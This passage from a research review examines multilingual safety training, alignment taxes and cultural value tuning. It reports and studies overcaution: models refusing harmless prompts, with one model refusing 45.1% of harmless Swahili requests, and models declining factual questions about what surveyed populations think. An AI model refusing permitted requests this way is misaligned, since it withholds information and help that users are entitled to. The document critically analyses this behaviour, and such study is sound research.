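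Yoon and colleagues present this experiment as a check on their method, since both approaches give English the highest Safety Cost within the Qwen3 family. The check is reasonable, but it is also their only comparison with a model that never had safety training, and it contradicts the paper's main claim.

The Safety Cost was higher than in English for 13 of the 20 combinations of model and language: all ten for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, three of five for Llama and none for Qwen3. The word "consistently" is accurate for Qwen2.5 and Gemma, but not for all four models.

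Other models resemble Qwen3. Neuwinger and colleagues built pairs of nearly identically worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless, in up to 60 languages and counted how often models refused the harmless ones. Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, refused 20.8% of them in English and an average of 10.3% in the other languages. The rates were 10.3% and 2.7% for Olmo 3 7B, and 6.4% and 4.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. All three also refused more in English on a second set of prompts. These figures cover only refusals, so they could miss a loss of detail in the answers. Still, they suggest that over-refusal is often worse in English, probably because English dominates the safety data.

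### Refusal training in twelve European languages

Developers could add more languages to that data. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested the effect of this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They created RefusEU, a dataset with more than 4,000 examples in each of twelve European languages. Each example contains a harmful request, a refusal as the better answer and a harmful reply as the worse one. AI models wrote all the examples. A researcher reviewed machine translations of 100 examples per language and found that every better answer was a real refusal.

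The team started with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 whose safety behaviour did not work. They trained each with DPO on four mixes of languages, then tested the resulting models on 1,400 new harmful requests per language. The table shows the percentage that received harmful answers. The paper classifies English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

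| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Eleven languages, no English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve, balanced | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

After English-only training, 19.8% of the large model's answers in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak were harmful, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after balanced training. For this model, the results support the abstract's conclusion that training in English alone is not enough.

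In Krasnodębska and colleagues' table, balanced data was the least safe of the four mixes for the small 8B model. It left 3.5% harmful answers across all twelve languages, compared with 2.5% for English-only training. Yet they write that balanced data gave the safest results at both model sizes.

The balanced mix is also twelve times the size of the English one (34,668 examples against 2,889), so the 70B result could come from the extra data as well as from the extra languages. Another set of runs removed this difference by training the 8B model on 2,889 examples from one language at a time. English data worked best, again leaving 2.5% harmful answers on average. French data left about 3.5%, and Latvian data left about 21% on average and 35% in English. Training also transferred well between some related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

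English-only training may look so good for the 8B model partly because the model often stopped replying in the user's language. After this training, it answered Slovak requests in Slovak only 23% of the time, down from 74%. Across the six low-resource languages, the rate fell from 84% to 47%. A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, but less useful to someone who can't read it. Balanced training kept the low-resource average higher, at 70%, but French replies to French requests fell from 98% to 22%. The 70B model nearly always used the right language, whatever its training mix.

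### Exam scores and written answers

According to the abstract of the same paper, multilingual safety training need not reduce general performance, as measured by Global MMLU. The 70B model's scores support this. The table shows them alongside results from a second test, in which the models rephrased a text, gave an opinion or wrote a polite request in up to four sentences. An AI judge scored how correctly each answer did the task, from 1 to 5.

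| 70B model | Global MMLU, high-resource | Global MMLU, low-resource | Correctness, high-resource | Correctness, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 76.4 | 68.5 | 4.53 | 4.15 |
| English only | 76.2 | 68.5 | 4.72 | 3.48 |
| Six high-resource languages | 76.1 | 68.3 | 3.95 | 3.55 |
| Eleven languages, no English | 76.3 | 68.5 | 4.17 | 3.71 |
| All twelve, balanced | 76.2 | 68.2 | 4.32 | 3.31 |

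No average score on Global MMLU fell by more than 0.4 points. With balanced data, the alignment tax was 0.17 points in the high-resource languages and 0.34 in the low-resource ones. Scores fell most in Lithuanian, by 0.74 points, and did not fall in English. This pattern matches the prediction in claim A, but the losses are too small for a user to notice. The low-resource average covers only Polish, Czech and Lithuanian, because Global MMLU doesn't include the other three languages.

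After balanced training, correctness fell by 0.21 points in the high-resource languages and 0.84 in the low-resource ones. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, these are losses of about 6% and 27%. The decline was 0.30 in Polish and 0.48 in Czech, but more than one point in Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The balanced mix made the 70B model safest in low-resource languages, but also caused its largest loss of correctness there.

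Fluency, which the same judge scored separately, rose in ten of the twelve languages after balanced training. The model's Latvian therefore read more naturally, but its answers did what the user asked less often. A multiple-choice exam would not detect this. In earlier experiments on InstructGPT and on Indian languages, the largest losses were also on tasks where the model had to write an answer.

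The training data is a likely cause, because the better answer in every RefusEU example is a refusal, and nothing rewards a model for helping with a harmless request. The model may have learned to refuse or lecture more generally, and a refusal to rephrase a sentence would score badly for correctness but well for fluency. This is a guess, because Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

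The correctness scores deserve some caution because they come from only 50 prompts per language and one AI judge, and the paper has no human check. Some of the 8B figures can't be right as printed. Before training, the 8B model's fluency score is identical to its correctness score in each of the six low-resource languages, which looks like a copying error. A similar error may affect the English-only row for the 70B model, where the two scores match in German, Italian and Spanish. The 70B results before training and after balanced training have no such matches, and they contain the study's strongest evidence for an uneven tax.

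For the small model in low-resource languages, translating a request into English and the answer back gave better results than answering directly, even with the ordinary version of Llama 3.1. Translation brought little benefit for the 70B model.

### Adding ordinary requests and local harms

In an earlier experiment, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained on more than refusals. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 per language. The writers marked each prompt as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognize, or a local one, which requires knowledge of a culture or its history to recognize. A question about how many detergent capsules would kill someone is global. A question about why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education is local. About a third of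 the 7,419 prompts were local.

The team based a larger training set on some of these prompts and used it to tune an early version of Aya 23 8B in six languages. Only 15% of the training examples concerned safety, and the rest were ordinary requests. SFT followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 54.7%, and the tuned model won 71% of comparisons with the original on general questions. These results show no sign of a tax, but the original had received none of this training, so the gain from the ordinary examples could hide a loss from the safety examples.

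Training on local harms alone reduced harmful answers to global prompts by 77.8%, beating training on global harms alone by 11.6%. This suggests that teaching a model what one community finds harmful doesn't have to weaken its safeguards for everyone else. The result is indirect evidence about claim B, since it concerns safety rather than general ability.

In a larger test, Neuwinger and colleagues trained models in 44 languages on refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instructions, first with SFT and then with DPO. The table shows how often each model answered harmful prompts in languages other than English and refused harmless ones.

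| Model and stage | Harmful prompts answered, other languages | Harmless prompts refused, English | Harmless prompts refused, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, before | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.4% |
| After SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| After SFT | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.4% |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% |
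| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| After SFT | 1.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

SFT made all three models much safer outside English but also made them refuse more harmless requests there, while such refusals in English fell or stayed the same. DPO removed most of the increase for Llama and all of it for Apertus, but a large increase remained for Olmo. The final Olmo model refused 10.1% of harmless prompts in English and 45.1% in Swahili, up from 0.3%. It answered only 1.0% of harmful Swahili prompts, down from 20.3%.

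The true rates of over-refusal may be lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Mislabelled prompts could inflate the rates before and after training, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.3% to 45.1%. The same training data did not have this effect on every model; Llama's refusal rate for harmless Swahili prompts went from 5.8% to 5.6%.

This training also lowered scores on English benchmarks. After both stages, MMLU scores fell by 8.4 points for Llama and 4.8 for Olmo, but barely changed for Apertus. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 7 to 16 points, in line with the reasoning losses that earlier safety training caused. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general instruction data was partly responsible. They ran these tests only in English, so they can't show whether the losses differed between languages.

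The training method can matter as much as the data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of carrying a model's English safety behaviour into other languages. The researchers trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then averaged scores on a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
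|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 64.7 |
| SFT | 17.7 | 59.2 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 65.2 |
| Self-distillation | 48.2 | 66.8 |

Self-distillation trains a model on its own behaviour. One copy receives a harmful request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. A second copy receives only the Bengali request and learns to match the first copy's word choices. The model does not imitate answers from an outside source, which may be why it kept its general abilities.

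After SFT, Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Lost knowledge alone would not push a score below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions. Qwen3 lost only 5.5 points with the same method. The published averages show that the size of the tax can depend heavily on the model and the training method, even when the safety prompts are the same, but they don't show which languages lost most.

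Answers that make no sense can also distort safety scores. Qin and colleagues count an answer to a harmful prompt as a failure if it is unsafe or makes no sense. After one version of self-distillation, Qwen3 still failed on 63.8% of prompts in Swahili. Only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe, while 57.1% made no sense, so the main problem was that the model could barely write Swahili.

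## Refused questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa

A needless refusal can also withhold facts about people's values. Pollsters have asked Egyptians whether they would support a woman as president, so the question of what Egyptians think about it has a factual answer. If a model refuses to give that answer, Egyptian users learn less about their own society, even if the model's exam scores stay the same.

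Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, tested seven models on questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. A 2026 revision, *The Alignment Veto*, extended the test to 26 models, including several from different stages of training. It found that aligned models refuse sensitive questions more often than neutral questions, and that when they refuse, their internal probabilities favor slightly better answers than the ones they give freely. The evidence for the first finding is fairly good, but the second is much less certain.

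### How the test scores answers

The test has 864 questions about 16 countries. Of the questions, 291 come from the World Values Survey and 573 from the 2022 Arab Opinion Index, which interviewed 33,300 people in 14 Arab countries. The team used three kinds of prompt. In the neutral prompt, they gave the model only the question. In the role-play prompt, they told it to imagine being, for example, an average Egyptian, and in the observer prompt, they asked it how an average Egyptian would respond.

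The team also sorted the questions into three tiers. About 5% are neutral, such as those about the importance of family, and about 92% are mildly sensitive, such as those about political participation. The remaining 29 questions are in the sensitive tier, which covers topics like homosexuality, women's roles, religious tolerance and violence.

The alignment score measures how close an answer is to the survey average:

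*alignment score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)*

Suppose Jordanians average 3.1 on a question with options from 1 to 4, and the model answers 2. The answer is off by 1.1 on a scale with a range of 3, so it scores 1 − 1.1/3 = 0.63. An answer of 3 would score 0.97. Choosing at random would score 0.65 on average, so a score of 0.7 on this question would be only slightly better than chance.

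The study's "safety tax" is about refusals:

*safety tax = refusal rate on sensitive questions − refusal rate on neutral questions*

Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the neutral ones, a safety tax of 11.5 percentage points. Unlike an alignment tax, the safety tax compares a single model's refusal rates on two sets of questions, so it can be large even if the model's answers have become more accurate. Yoon and colleagues' Safety Cost is also different, because it depends on a judge's preferences between answers.

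The safety tax is positive partly by definition, because the annotation guide describes sensitive questions as ones on topics that safety-trained models frequently refuse. Differences in the tax between models and between training stages are therefore more informative than its average.

### Refusals by model and training stage

The safety tax was positive for 21 of the 26 models. It was highest, at 37.6 points, for ALLaM, an Arabic-specialized model. GPT-5's was −2.9 points, meaning it refused sensitive questions slightly less often than neutral ones. GPT-5 also answered sensitive questions fairly accurately, scoring 0.756 with observer prompts, so alignment does not have to cause frequent refusals.

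Refusal rates did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the OLMo 3 family, the finished 32-billion-parameter model had a safety tax of 25.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But all three sizes of Gemma 3 refused less than 6% of the sensitive questions.

OLMo's developers released a version of the model from each training stage. The table shows results for the larger model with role-play prompts. The last column multiplies the alignment score by the share of questions answered, so a refusal counts as zero.

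| OLMo 3 32B | Sensitive questions refused | Alignment score when it answered | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 | 0.38 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 |
| Finished model | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 |

The refusal rate more than halved during supervised fine-tuning, from 20.5% in the base model, then almost quadrupled by the finished model. The paper instead describes a rise from the base model onwards. The base model's rate probably reflects failures to answer in the right form more than caution.

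The answers the model did give became more accurate, so this part of the test shows a negative alignment tax. With refusals scored as zero, the finished model is still better than the base model but worse than the versions after SFT and DPO. Zero is a harsh score for a refusal, since declining to answer can be better than misinforming someone. But leaving refusals out would hide the fact that some users wanted an answer and didn't get one.

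Another AI model had labelled the refusals, and it counted some answers as refusals. Three people checked 500 of these labels and found that 136 (27%) were for responses that contained an answer. Typically, the model had said it had no data and then given an estimate. Correcting for this lowered the average safety tax across all 26 models from 7.3 points to 6.2. The tax changed little for most models, but for Fanar, another Arabic model, it fell from 20.5 points to 1.9.

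### Differences between countries

Scores on the sensitive questions ranged from 0.532 for Algeria to 0.731 for Palestine, a spread of 19.8 points on a 100-point scale. The models were most accurate about Palestine, but they also refused questions about it most often, at a rate of 35.2%. Neither country was in the World Values Survey data, so their scores depend only on the sensitive questions from the Arab Opinion Index. With so few questions, chance could explain part of the spread.

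All 16 countries are in the same region, so the study can't show whether models would refuse less often for Americans. On average across all models, naming a nationality made only a small difference. The models refused 21.8% of sensitive questions with neutral prompts and 24.1% with role-play prompts.

In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused in 43 of 60 cases involving North Koreans and 20 of 60 involving Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Bias tests usually discard refusals before scoring, which would have hidden this difference. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to name the emotions that people of different nationalities would feel, and also found more refusals for North Korea and Saudi Arabia.

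Refusals of political requests follow a similar pattern. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that ten commercial models refused 34% of requests to criticize governments and leaders in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14% in permissive ones. Together, these results support a version of claim A in which at least some models refuse more often for some countries than for others. They don't show how much of the difference alignment caused, because none of the studies compares a model before and after alignment.

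Whether a model refuses also depends on the question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that Llama 3.1 8B declined questions about whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, however they worded the prompt. AceGPT, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, declined a question about national pride.

People also skip some survey questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of European values, excluded eight questions that at least one model would not answer. Four of these were also among the questions people most often left unanswered. A model that declines such a question may be behaving like many of the people surveyed, but that is a poor reason to refuse a user who only wants to know what the survey found.

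### What the model's probabilities suggest

When a model refuses a question, researchers can still calculate an implied average answer from the probabilities it first gave to the numbered options.

Suppose a model refuses the Jordanian question but assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% to options 1 to 4. The implied answer is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. That is 0.3 below the survey average of 3.1, so it scores 0.90.

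On the sensitive questions, this internal score averaged 0.718 when models refused and 0.690 when they answered, a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The team interprets this difference as an "alignment veto", in which a model has learned roughly what people in a country think but its training stops it from giving that answer.

Similar cases occur without refusals. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, studied 18 open models' knowledge of mythology. The models' internal activity clearly distinguished less dominant traditions, such as Finnish and Slavic mythology, but their answers tended towards figures from dominant ones. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models gave more local answers when the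 prompt named the culture. Both findings make it more plausible that a model could encode a country's views without expressing them.

### Suppressed knowledge and wrong knowledge

Less cautious alignment would help a model with suppressed knowledge, which refuses questions it could answer roughly correctly. But if a model answers readily and inaccurately because its knowledge is wrong, fewer refusals would only produce more wrong answers. That model needs better information about the country.

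Zahraei and Asgari's study uses LGBTQ+ questions as its main example of suppressed knowledge and gender equality as its main example of wrong knowledge. Libyans, for example, average 1.1 on a ten-point scale of whether homosexuality is justifiable, where 1 means never. One version of OLMo refused to answer as a Libyan but correctly predicted 1 when asked how a Libyan would respond, which fits the description of suppressed knowledge well.

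The averages by topic fit less well.

| Topic | Questions | Refused | Alignment score when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

Models refused LGBTQ+ questions almost twice as often as questions about gender equality, but when they answered, they averaged 0.58 on both topics. The paper calls the LGBTQ+ answers reasonably accurate and the gender-equality answers bad, but the equal averages don't support that distinction. Domestic violence would be a better example of suppressed knowledge, because models refused over a quarter of those questions but were accurate when they answered.

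Suppression also varies within topics. The team classed eleven questions as suppressed, two of them about gender equality. For instance, another version of OLMo refused to say whether university matters more for boys than for girls when asked to answer as a Jordanian, but its answer as an observer matched the Jordanian average exactly.

Comparing the two kinds of prompt gives somewhat stronger evidence. Observer prompts lowered the refusal rate on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. With role-play prompts, the models' internal probabilities were closer to the survey data when the models refused than when they answered. With observer prompts, the probabilities were closer when the models answered. We would expect this reversal if observer prompts drew out the accurate answers and left mostly inaccurate ones among the refusals. Neither of the other tiers showed it.

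Observer prompts can help even when a model rarely refuses. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four newer models to role-play or predict people's answers to World Values Survey questions. GPT-5.4 gave usable answers to about 97% of the questions either way, but its predictions moved more than twice as far towards the survey data as its role-played answers did. Recovering refused answers therefore can't explain most of that improvement. Predicting a population's answers may be an easier task than role-playing one of its members.

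### Why hidden knowledge remains uncertain

The result is based on 29 questions. The team compared refused and answered cases of the same question and found an average difference of 0.025. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if there were no real effect. Excluding the mislabelled refusals raised the difference to 0.030.

The team then had three AI judges rate all 864 questions for sensitivity, without showing them which ones models had refused. This gave a wider tier of 222 questions, including the original 29, where the average difference was zero.

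An effect still appeared when the team measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the full spread of people's answers, instead of comparing averages. The refused cases were closer to the survey data in both tiers, by 0.061 for the 29 questions but only 0.028 for the 222. For the original questions, this pattern held in only 11 of the 17 instruction-tuned models that the team could compare.

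Part of the advantage may come from uncertainty. If a model has no information about Jordan and gives all four options equal probability, its implied answer is 2.5. If the survey average is 3.1, that answer scores 0.80, well above the 0.718 reported for refusals. Comparing the full spread of answers doesn't remove this problem, because people's answers are spread out too.

A better test of knowledge is whether the probabilities change appropriately with the country, so the team checked whether models that refused favoured the most common answer in the named country over the most common answers elsewhere. In most models, this preference was weak or absent.

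The internal scores also depend on how the options are labelled. When the team reversed the order of the labels for one model, the score for a question changed by an average of 0.147 in either direction. The average score rose by 0.070, more than twice the difference between refused and answered questions. The team therefore treats the measure as exploratory and warns against relying on it for any single question.

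Finally, a model's initial probabilities may not predict what it would have written. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the option Llama 2 7B Chat initially rated most likely differed from its written answer more than 60% of the time, partly because the model often refused. In the newer study, the two matched 92.5% of the time, but that figure excludes refusals, which leave no written answer to check against.

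### Prompts in Arabic, Persian and Turkish

The team also translated the prompts into each country's main language. Accuracy fell in all three languages. The table shows the change in alignment score relative to English, averaged across all 26 models.

| Prompt | Arabic | Persian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | −0.016 | −0.036 | −0.054 |
| Observer | −0.033 | −0.092 | −0.076 |

The answers also varied less between countries in Arabic than in English. The models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of the questions in English and 66.5% in Arabic. The survey data shows that these countries differ, and that the Gulf states and the countries of north-west Africa form separate groups. Keleg (2025) criticizes the assumption that Arabs share one culture and recommends alignment data that reflects the variety within the Arab world.

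A weaker grasp of the language is one possible cause of the lower scores. To separate language skill from local knowledge, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages, including Arabic and Persian. They used two sets of exam questions, one about local culture and one that required no cultural knowledge, and calculated

*knowledge advantage = local-language gap on cultural questions − local-language gap on neutral questions*

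Each gap is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English. In a group of five languages that includes Persian, models were 0.76 units worse than in English on the neutral questions but only 0.07 units worse on the cultural ones. The difference, the knowledge advantage, was about 0.7 units, enough to roughly double the odds of a correct answer. It was positive in 98% of the charted combinations of model and language. By this account, a local language makes local knowledge easier to reach, but poor command of the language hides the benefit.

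The same could be true of the survey questions, but they have no neutral control to separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues tested factual questions, and the results may differ for opinions.

Translation errors could contribute too, though they don't explain the differences between languages. Bilingual reviewers rated the Arabic translations lowest (4.29 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for Turkish and 4.72 for Persian), yet scores fell least in Arabic.

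A third possibility is that changing the language changes the values a model expresses. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Claude became more collectivist when prompted in the user's native language, while Gemini became more individualist, even though the prompt named the same country in both languages. Language may also affect how well a model follows an instruction to represent a country. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), such instructions brought models 18.7% closer to the survey data in English but only 4.9% closer in Chinese.

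Refusal rates did not track accuracy. With role-play prompts, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 24.1% in English to about 16% in the local languages. This fits earlier evidence that safety behaviour learned in English is often less reliable in other languages. However, Wedgwood and colleagues found the opposite in two commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused few questions, but its refusals were concentrated in Arabic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused especially often in Arabic. An Arabic speaker may therefore get more refusals than an English speaker from one model and fewer from another.

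## Models tuned to one country's survey answers

Opinion surveys are well suited to testing claim B directly because people in dozens of countries have answered the same questions. Researchers can tune copies of one model on those questions, changing only which country's answers each copy is trained on.

### Fifty questions and nine cultures

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on survey answers from nine cultures. They picked 50 of the 294 questions in the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, migration and the role of women, and paired each question with each culture's typical answer. They divided cultures by language, so "Arabic" answers are an average for Jordan and Iraq, and "English" answers come from the United States. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic model learned to answer "strongly agree" and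 the English model "disagree".

Fifty examples are too few for training, so the team used GPT-4 to write five new versions of each question. They then made two variants of each version by swapping in synonyms, which gave 500 more examples. A filter removed sentences whose meaning had changed too much. Each model cost about $6 to tune. All of this data was in English, so the nine models learned different opinions in the same language.

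Li and colleagues tested the tuned models mainly on 59 datasets in the nine languages, mostly for recognizing hate speech, insults or spam. The models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average. To check whether tuning had weakened the models' general abilities, the team used the school mathematics test GSM8K and part of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks. Scores did not fall on most of these benchmarks, and some rose. The team suggests that cultural data may have some hidden connection with general reasoning.

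A simpler possible explanation is that training on hundreds of short survey answers could teach any model to answer briefly, whichever country the answers came from. That would raise scores on tests that expect a single label or number. Li and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 often discussed a sentence from several angles and wouldn't say whether it was offensive, while the tuned models gave a clear verdict.

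### Ten adapters and their exam scores

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned open models on the same survey data, added Greece, and published an MMLU score for every culture. They trained an adapter for each culture, which is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. All ten adapters started from the same model and were trained on answers to the same questions in English. One was for the United States, which provides the control needed for claim B.

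The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the version Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. For each answer letter, F1 combines how often the model is right when it picks that letter with how often it picks that letter when the letter is correct.

| Adapter | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 35.05 | 45.38 |
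| United States | 23.00 | 42.81 |
| Germany | 33.55 | 40.40 |
| Greece | 30.75 | 46.05 |
| Argentina and Mexico | 35.53 | 43.77 |
| Brazil | 46.41 | 40.11 |
| China | 38.21 | 41.35 |
| South Korea | 27.59 | 41.80 |
| Iraq and Jordan | 32.24 | 41.99 |
| Turkey | 19.74 | 43.93 |
| Bangladesh | 48.67 | 45.45 |
| Average without the United States | 34.74 | 42.76 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the alignment tax was 2.57 points with the US adapter and an average of 2.62 with the other nine, a difference of 0.05 points. The German adapter caused one of the largest losses, while the Bangladeshi adapter left the score almost unchanged. The base model lost 12 points with the US adapter and an average of only 0.3 with the other nine. There was no pattern of larger losses for less dominant cultures in either model.

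In the paper's table, the ten adapters trained from the instruction-tuned model average 42.78 on MMLU, compared with 45.38 for the model before this training. Eight of the ten score below that starting point, so a small loss in general performance is likely, although the paper's text reports an improvement.

Differences between individual adapters mean much less. Adilazuarda and colleagues repeated the experiment with the survey data translated into each culture's language. The US score rose from 42.81 to 49.18 for the instruction-tuned model and from 23.00 to 29.58 for the base model, even though the US data was in English both times. Something other than culture or language moved these scores by more than 6 points, which is more than any adapter for the instruction-tuned model lost.

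Someone could easily misread the second run as support for claim B. With translated answers, the instruction-tuned model scored 49.18 with the US adapter and an average of 40.77 with the other nine, a difference of more than 8 points. But those nine adapters had learned from text in nine other languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of values from the effect of language. The unexplained rise of 6.4 points in the US score also accounts for most of the difference.

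The MMLU results also depend on the scoring method. In the main results, the team scored the answer that the model wrote out. They also scored MMLU by the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. For the base model, switching to probabilities moved the Bangladeshi adapter from the best score of the ten (48.67) to the worst (22.53) and brought the US adapter within a point of the average for the others (28.37 against 29.35). For the instruction-tuned model, nine of the ten scores are identical under both methods, which looks like a copying error.

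### Training text and invalid answers

Scores varied much more when the team changed the kind of training text. Besides the survey answers, they used Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories that illustrate them. The table shows average MMLU scores for three instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
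|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| NormAd | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
| Survey and NormAd | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Gemma's scores of about 8 mostly reflect the way the test handled invalid answers, rather than a loss of knowledge. The scoring program looked for a letter from A to D after the word "Answer". If it found none, it recorded the answer as invalid and counted it as A. After training on NormAd alone, 82.7% of Gemma's answers were invalid.

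A model that chose A every time would score about 10. If a quarter of the correct answers are A, the model is right on 25% of its picks and finds 100% of the questions whose answer is A, so

*F1 for A = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4.*

The other three letters score 0, so the average over all four is 0.1, or 10 on a scale of 100, which is close to Gemma's 8.07. Training on NormAd probably led Gemma to continue with background and stories instead of answering with a letter. After the same training, Llama gave invalid answers to 72.3% of the questions, while Qwen, whose score held up, did so for 10.1%.

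Adding survey answers to the training data brought the rate of invalid answers to zero for all three models. Invalid answers therefore can't explain why Gemma scored 45.31 on MMLU when trained on the survey alone and 64.94 when trained on all three sources. Survey training may have taught the model to pick an option too quickly, and the longer texts may have counteracted this. The paper gives no starting MMLU score for Gemma or Qwen, so 64.94 could be a gain or a loss. Llama's 52.61 is 7 points above its starting score, which would be a negative tax.

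The same study also casts doubt on whether the adapters learned distinct values. Adilazuarda and colleagues tested every adapter on recognizing offensive language in all ten cultures. Among the adapters trained on survey data for the instruction-tuned Llama, the one for Argentina and Mexico did best in eight of the ten cultures, including the Arabic, Bengali and German ones. If each adapter had learned its own culture's norms, it should have outperformed the others on text from that culture.

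Their measure of distinctiveness divides each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter achieved on that culture, then averages the results. It would be 1 if every adapter scored best on its own culture. Llama's adapters averaged 0.76 when trained on survey data alone and 0.89 when trained on survey data and NormAd. Survey training cut Llama's invalid answers on these tests from 21.2% to 10.8% without improving its average score. Better formatting might therefore account for part of the improvement that Li and colleagues found.

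Recognizing insults is an indirect test of values, though. The study did not check whether the Turkish adapter answered new survey questions more like Turkish people would.

### From a survey answer to a pair of replies

*PLURAL* measured that kind of movement more directly and trained on more realistic text. It drew on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has answers from 156,658 people. *PLURAL* kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, dropping those about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. The remaining questions concern how people should behave and what is worth pursuing.

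For each of 20 countries, the team selected 100 people who together matched the population by sex, age and education. The team then gave a language model one person's answers to a group of questions, and the model generated five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice. Each situation came with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. A second step expanded both replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

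One pair came from the answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. In the invented situation, coworkers at her factory want to hold an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred reply tells her not to join. It warns that she could be fired, mentions her duty to support her family and recommends complaining to the personnel department or a government inspector. The rejected reply says that managers can't fire everyone and that change needs people who take a stand.

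A language model expanded a single survey answer into several paragraphs of argument, supplying nearly all of the reasoning. The team checked 50 pairs by hand and judged 98% faithful to the person's answers. They also found some misplaced details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

The researchers used DPO to train separate adapters for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, each on about 18,000 preference pairs. They tested the models against a different source, the GLOBE study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of unequal power. The models responded to 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored each response on the same scale.

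*error = average over the nine dimensions of |model's score − country's score|*

The Indian adapter cut Llama 3.1 8B's error by 27.7%, from 1.304 to 0.943. That was the largest improvement of the five, and Japan's was the smallest, at 15.7%. Telling the model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3%. The responses changed least on gender equality, perhaps because the original model's safety training discourages unequal treatment of men and women.

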